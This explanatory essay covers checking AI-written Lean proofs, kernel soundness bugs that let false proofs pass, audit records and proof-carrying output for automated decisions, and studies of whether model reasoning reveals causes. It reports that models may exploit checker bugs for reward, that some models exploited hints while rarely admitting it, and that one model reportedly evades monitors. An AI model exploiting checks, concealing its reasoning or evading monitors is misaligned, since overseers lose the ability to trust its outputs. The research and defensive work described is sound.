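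Individual mathematicians ran their own checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. This matters because altering a definition in the library could change a theorem's meaning without changing its wording.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, recompiled all 175,187 files and used nanoda, a checker that doesn't share the official kernel's code, to check the 1.5 million declarations the results depend on. Both men used Claude Code, an Anthropic tool, to run the checks on a proof that came from Anthropic. Compilers and kernels produced the results of these checks, which avoids the problem of having Claude judge the proof. Rubinstein also published his scripts so that others can repeat the checks without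 Claude.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein put it through six kernels in a five-hour run, and all six accepted it.

These checks leave very little room for doubt that the theorem follows from Lean's axioms. They were also easier than most in one respect, because the whole claim comes down to a short statement that other people had written and vetted before the proof existed. For the Stacks Project, by contrast, AI agents produced the formal definitions and statements along with the proofs. A company that encodes its leave policy can't take the policy from a library like Mathlib either, so the first of Buzzard's questions would be the hardest for it to answer.

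The checks don't explain the proof. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to it with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page second draft reduces the Riemann Hypothesis to thirteen other hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on the day of the announcement. The institute's rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

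### A false proof that two checkers accepted

Four months earlier, Lean had accepted a proof of a false statement. The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Repeating this from 3 gives 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and nobody has proved or refuted it.

Lean's creator describes what happened in July (de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*):

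- **25 July:** Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the conjecture, made with AI assistance, that Lean accepted.
- **28 July:** Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers pushed a fix one hour later.

The kernel skipped a check when it processed one kind of definition. De Moura emphasises that this was a programming error and not a flaw in Lean's logic. Another part of Lean normally performs the check before the definition reaches the kernel, so a mathematician writing ordinary Lean would not have run into the bug. Triggering it required a program that passed the definition directly to the kernel.

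The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main outside checker. That version performed the check the official kernel skipped, but it had a different bug, which nanoda's developers had fixed the week before. The proof was built so that the part the official kernel skipped was one the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

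The release notes for the repair, *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), therefore advise people who check possibly malicious proofs to update both Lean and nanoda. Updating doesn't recheck proofs that the old versions accepted, so someone also has to run those again. This is tedious but mechanical, and a proof written in good faith should normally pass.

### A summer of kernel bugs

The Collatz case was one of several. An earlier release had fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026). In August the developers fixed three more flaws that allowed false proofs. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found all three using the company's internal models and reported them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) records how other checkers handled them.

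| Fault | Repaired | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Hulin's bug | 22 July | The recommended procedure for untrusted proofs was not affected |
| Collatz bug | 28 July | lean4lean had the same bug, and an old nanoda had a different one |
| Stored results of earlier comparisons | 21 August | nanoda rejected the false proofs |
| Incomplete test of whether something is a proposition | 21 August | nanoda accepted the false proof, and lean4lean is believed to be unaffected |
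| Memory corruption | 21 August | Checkers that don't run on Lean's own runtime were not affected |

Lean isn't unusual in this. In March 2026 a researcher using Claude Opus 4.6 found seven soundness bugs in Rocq. Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and more may turn up at any time, according to *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post responding to the Collatz case.

Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, attributes the spike in reported bugs to AI models having become very good at finding them. He had previously known of very few bugs in Lean's checkers that could let a false proof through. A rise in reported bugs can therefore mean that people are searching harder, and each repair improves the kernel. The rise does show that few bugs were known earlier partly because people had not searched much for them.

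The August bugs required deliberately constructed input. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) explains that they matter for proofs from an untrusted source but not for people who only compile their own code. A model's proof should probably count as untrusted, at least if the model was trained with a reward for any proof the kernel accepted, because a false proof that passed would have earned the same reward as a valid one. So far this worry is theoretical. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to, only "publicity stunts" made to look that way.

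### What the list of axioms reveals

In September the security company Trail of Bits published a very short apparent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with Lean's blue check marks. (Anthropic's genuine formalisation has 13 million lines.) Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows that the fault lay outside Lean's kernel. Lean has both a mathematical definition and a fast compiled version of a certain text-handling function, and the two gave different results on one extreme input. A proof that used both could derive a contradiction, and from that Fermat's theorem.

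Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, but the list for the false Fermat proof had a fourth, which lets Lean accept the result of compiled code on trust. A reader who checked the list would have had reason to doubt the proof. The developers merged a fix for a related memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the mismatch itself five days after it.

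The same list shows that the Riemann proof can't have used the Fermat trick. Sutherland compiled it with Lean 4.33.1, which still contained the mismatch, but the proof's main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms, and the trick requires the fourth.

An extra axiom can also be legitimate. Nine days after Alpöge's release, Axiom published related results for other number systems, in about 1.33 million lines of Lean. Inc. Russia reports that these results take three published theorems as axioms, so they hold only if those theorems are true and Axiom stated them correctly in Lean. Specialists can see from the list of axioms which three statements to compare with the original papers.

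The list of axioms can't reveal a kernel bug. If the kernel wrongly accepts a step, the false proof may not need any additional axioms.

### How independent the kernels are

Checking a proof with several kernels is the main defence against a bug in any one of them, but it can miss a bug they share. De Moura concludes from the Collatz case that this defence still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs. That was a fair conclusion on 1 August. Three weeks later, the developers repaired the faulty proposition test. In that case, a single false proof had passed both the official kernel and nanoda, apparently because both contained the same mistake.

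As with several translators, an extra checker helps only against errors it doesn't share with the others. Of the five faults in the table, lean4lean shared one with the official kernel and nanoda shared another. Lean4lean shared its fault because its developer had adapted that part from the official kernel. On 25 July, the official kernel, lean4lean and a copy of nanoda that was a week out of date would presumably all have accepted the Collatz file.

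Using independent kernels also gives less protection against someone who is deliberately trying to get a false proof accepted. A mathematician's honest mistake is very unlikely to trigger a bug in one kernel, let alone bugs in two. But someone who builds a false proof on purpose can study both kernels and combine their bugs, as happened in the Collatz file. Adding more kernels makes this harder, and Breitner counts 36 checkers in a public collection. He still thought the real solution was a checker that has itself been proved correct.

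His first attempt, begun with Claude on 30 July, was a checker that would use set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, to justify every step it took, giving the user a set-theoretic argument for each proof it accepted. It checked a sizeable part of Mathlib, but he abandoned it because it was too slow to be practical. His later checker, con-leche, was among those used on the Riemann proof. It comes with a single formal proof that it can never accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is sound.

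A proof like that removes the two main worries about a kernel, which are programming errors in its checking rules and flaws in Lean's logic. But some program still has to check the proof, and the proof covers con-leche's code, not the compiler that translates it or the computer that runs it. In August, a memory bug in the software beneath the kernel corrupted the data, so the false proof would have passed even if the kernel's rules for accepting proofs had been perfect.

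### A proof about a model of the system

Murray and van Oorschot (2018) and *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* (January 2026) argue more generally that a proof covers a model of a system and not the system itself. For the parental-leave checker, the model is a formula and two numbers. The system also includes the payroll database that supplied the numbers, the compiler, the server and the page where Sam reads the answer.

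De Moura's point about independent checkers doesn't answer this criticism, and it wasn't meant to. Checking a proof with several kernels can make it very likely that a theorem about the model is correct, but they can all accept the proof even if the model leaves out the part of the system that fails. This gap between model and system hardly exists in pure mathematics, because the theorem itself is the goal. It is widest for software and for decisions about people, the uses that Pramaana and Midas advertise.

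On 5 February 2026, the company Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries by CE Labs, which uses formal verification. CE Labs replied a week later that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) rejects this claim, though the company is a party to the dispute and complains that CE Labs blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes.

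If CE Labs is right, its proofs guaranteed everything they were supposed to, which is real evidence for their value, but its customers were still running libraries with five vulnerabilities. Those customers would have learned little from the label "verified" unless they also knew which functions the proofs covered and what the proofs assumed about the rest of the code.

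## What an audit record shows about an answer

An audit record can show what the proof behind a single answer covers and assumes, if it contains enough detail for an outsider to repeat and challenge each step.

### What the record has to contain

For the decision that Sam may take parental leave, the record needs six items.

| Item | In Sam's case | What an outsider can ask | Step open to review |
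|---|---|---|---|
| Source text and its version | The leave policy in force when Sam asked | Is this the right policy? | Choosing premises |
| Formalisation | The formula that counts all months | Does it mean what the policy means? | Translating |
| Facts, and who supplied each one | 8 and 6 months, from payroll | Are they true? | Choosing premises |
| Certificate | The seven-line derivation | Does each line follow? | Deriving |
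| Checker and its version | Lean 4.33.1, say | Has anyone found a bug in it since? | Deriving |
| Wording shown to Sam | "You may take parental leave" | Does it promise more than L(Sam)? | Reporting |

If the company stores only the formula, the facts and the derivation, an auditor can rerun the proof and it will pass again, but the auditor can't compare the formula with the policy text. If a model took the facts from Sam's message, the record also needs the message, so that an auditor can see that the model turned "I've been here for 14 months" into 14 months of permanent employment. The record needs the checker's version too, so that when someone finds a bug like the one in the Collatz case, the company can tell which old certificates to rerun. Refusals also need records, including the reason that Jülich requires with every "Undetermined".

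A company could also rewrite a record after someone complains. The usual protection is a *hash*, a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes a design in which each log entry includes a commitment to the earlier entries, such as a hash of them, so altering an old entry invalidates the later ones. A third party can check the signatures on the facts, reapply the policy to them and follow the chain of hashes. A company that controls the whole log could still recompute every hash after the altered entry, so an outsider has to keep a copy of a recent hash to detect the change. Checking the chain also won't reveal a decision that nobody logged.

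The wording needs similar protection. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a prototype that signs a hash of each output. The verifier recomputes the hash from the exact text the user received, so the check would fail if someone had added "from Monday" to Sam's reply. According to the paper, a passing check establishes where the text came from and that nobody changed it, but not that the text is safe or complies with a policy.

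### Proof-carrying output

Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, combine a proof with a log in a scheme they call *proof-carrying output*. It uses a *predicate* φ, a yes-or-no condition on an input x and an output y, which must be decidable. For the leave policy with all months counted, x is the pair (t, p), y is "yes" or "no", and

φ((t, p), y) = 1 if y is "yes" and t + p ≥ 12, or if y is "no" and t + p < 12

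with φ = 0 otherwise. Applied to Sam, the scheme would work like this:

1. A named authority publishes φ. For parental leave this could be the employer, and for income tax the tax office.
2. Payroll signs the inputs, t = 8 and p = 6. The scheme takes signed documents and multiple-choice selections as inputs, so no model has to interpret a message from Sam.
3. The AI system returns "yes" with a proof that φ((8, 6), "yes") = 1.
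4. The company has an independent program check the proof.
5. Before acting on the answer, the company commits the query, φ, the answer, the checker's version, the time and the proof to a ledger that allows additions but no changes.
6. If there is an audit, the company reveals the proof, and the auditor compares it with the commitment.

A commitment is *binding*, meaning the company can't change the record later, and *hiding*, meaning outsiders can't read it before the audit. A plain hash of Sam's record wouldn't hide it, because anyone could hash every plausible pair of months and look for a match. Commitment schemes therefore normally mix in a secret random string. Avni and colleagues also list temporal ordering, which shows that the entry came before the action, and audit correctness, which concerns the final check.

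Together these properties prevent the company from denying that it gave the answer or claiming after a lawsuit that it had relied on a different rule. A proof alone can't do this, because someone could write it years after the decision.

The cryptography does not determine whether temp months should count. If the employer had published the permanent-months formula, the same steps would have committed the company to a proven "no". Payroll's signature shows that payroll supplied the numbers 8 and 6, which may still be wrong. Avni and colleagues state that the scheme does not cover the correctness of the specification, the authenticity of the inputs or free-form prose. They have working implementations for tax computation, autonomous-vehicle compliance and recommendation transparency.

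For a predicate as simple as Sam's, the proof adds almost nothing, because the auditor could evaluate φ directly. A proof saves work only when checking it is easier than deciding the question without it. The commitment is more useful, and the researchers also call it their main contribution to security.

A φ published by a named authority is better than a start-up's own version of the tax code, but the authority still needs evidence that φ matches the law. *Law And Order* (2026) gets such evidence from tax returns. A language model reads a tax form and its official instructions and writes a function for each cell. A program compares the results, cell by cell, with an independently generated set of returns, and the model rewrites any function that gives a different value. The researchers accept the code only when every cell matches. Checking the intermediate cells can expose mistakes that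 cancel out in the final total.

Checking the code against sample tax returns tests it but doesn't prove it correct. If none of the returns includes the sale of a home, the code could handle home sales wrongly and still pass. An audit record for an answer based on such code should therefore identify the sample returns, so an auditor can see whether any resembled the customer's case.

### A card for each response

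Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, proposes attaching a "Universal Assurance Card" to each response in high-stakes uses. Unlike proof-carrying output, the card is meant to work with prose. A model splits the response into claims and judges whether the retrieved documents support or contradict each one. Lean then checks the calculations based on those judgements. The card gives one of four verdicts:

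- **Certified:** every required check passed.
- **Partial:** the response goes out, but the card names parts of the process that nobody verified.
- **Residue:** only some of the claims could be certified, and the card lists the ones the system dropped.
- **Abstain:** the system gives no answer, and the card states why.

It also has fields for the source documents, the verifier's version, and hashes of the model version and the prompt template.

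Koomullil labels the card "specified", meaning that he has written its fields and a consistency rule in Lean's notation but hasn't included them in the compiled code. The code does contain the 22 types of certificate that the card is supposed to summarise. He describes the remaining work as engineering, which is plausible, since the rule only compares numbers and short lists. But compiling the rule would establish only that a card's verdict agrees with its other fields. An auditor would still have to check the certificates separately. He estimates that rechecking a certificate typically takes under a tenth of a second. Producing the certificates might multiply the cost of a response by 5 to 20, though he hasn't measured this.

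He illustrates the card with an invented case, in which a clinical system recommends the blood thinner apixaban for a 62-year-old with poor kidney function. One of the twelve claims in its answer is that the patient's kidney function, 22 mL/min, is within the drug's range. The label in the example requires at least 25, so the system drops that claim and certifies the other eleven, which carry 92% of the weight. It then releases an answer warning that the standard dose is outside the label and that the patient needs a lower dose or a different drug.

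That is better advice than the original, but the warning is a new claim and was almost certainly not among the eleven. The 92% therefore describes a list of claims that differs from what the doctor reads. None of the card's fields contains the response or a hash of it, although the certificates the card refers to might. Adding a hash would tie the card to the exact text, but someone would still have to compare the text with the list.

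In the third iteration of a test, on questions from a public collection, one of the certificates caught every contradiction that Koomullil had planted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the other responses. Its guarantee still depends on a model correctly judging what the documents support. Koomullil distinguishes "computational verification", which shows that an output meets a stated specification given its inputs, from "semantic verification", such as showing that a diagnosis is correct. He doesn't attempt semantic verification.

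### Whether written reasoning reveals the cause

None of these records shows why the model gave its answer. A company could also store the reasoning that many models write before answering, but that reasoning may leave out what influenced the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether models mentioned the hints that had influenced their answers. Young summarises the results in *Lie to Me* (2026) and repeats the design with 12 open-weight models. He uses six kinds of hint that all point to a wrong answer, including a professor's supposed opinion, a claim that the model gave this answer before, and an answer key supposedly obtained without permission. If a model changes its answer to the hinted one, Young checks whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

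According to Young, Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints that influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

These rates depend heavily on the test. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, which he attributes to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found 59% for the same model and 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. The 12 models Young tested ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. On average, they acknowledged 79.4% of the hints about an unauthorised answer key but only 35.5% of those about their own supposed earlier answer.

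In a rough keyword count, Young's models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. A company that stored only the final answers would lose most of these acknowledgements.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. It also reported that Astra can sometimes evade monitors, based largely on tests in which the model was told to try.

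Planted hints are artificial, so these percentages can't be applied to a decision about parental leave. But they show that a model's failure to mention a factor is weak evidence that the factor had no influence.

### When the cause matters

A valid certificate supports an answer even if the model didn't use it to reach that answer. If the model picked "yes" at random and only then looked for a proof, the seven lines would still show that "yes" follows from the formula and the two numbers. Under Koomullil's definition, a certificate's validity doesn't depend on the model's weights, prompt or random choices.

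This applies only to the derivation. If the model chose the all-months formula because Sam sounded hopeful, the certificate is still valid, but nobody has a good reason to trust the formula. If a lawyer approved the formula and payroll supplied the numbers, the model had nothing left to choose, so its reasons don't affect whether Sam should get the leave.

The cause of an answer matters more when the rules allow either answer. Suppose a bank's policy says that staff *may* refuse a loan if the applicant's debts are high relative to income. A system could prove that a refusal complies with the policy, and that an approval does too. An applicant who alleges discrimination might accept both proofs and still argue that she would have got the loan if her religion had been different.

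*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested for such effects by changing one attribute of an application and comparing the model's decisions. Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants described as belonging to a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the change reversed the decision, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair with identical finances, it treated the debt ratio as insurmountable in one response and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. In hiring, most of the gender effects favoured women. The paper uses "bias" for any such systematic shift and leaves open whether a particular one is unfair.

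Reading one applicant's record couldn't have revealed an effect this small. But if the record identifies the model version, the prompt and the settings, an auditor can test for the effect by running the same model on altered applications.

A rule that fully determines the answer leaves less room for this. The leave formula has no variable for religion, so Sam's religion can't affect the derivation, though it could affect how a model reads his message. The rule may still disadvantage a group whose members often work as temps, but the formula makes it possible to examine this.

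The cause also matters to an inspector who wants to know how the system will treat the next temp. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much a model's explanation helps with such predictions. They used 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in age. Other models saw the answer to the first case and predicted the answer to the second, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is

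(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

so an explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 85% scores 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 25% of the possible improvement. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, including stronger ones, which suggests that models have some knowledge of how they decide.

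However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

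An inspector can use the all-months formula to work out the next temp's answer by adding two numbers, as long as the company keeps using that formula. If a model translates the policy again for every question, the stored formulas are only a sample of the ones it might write.
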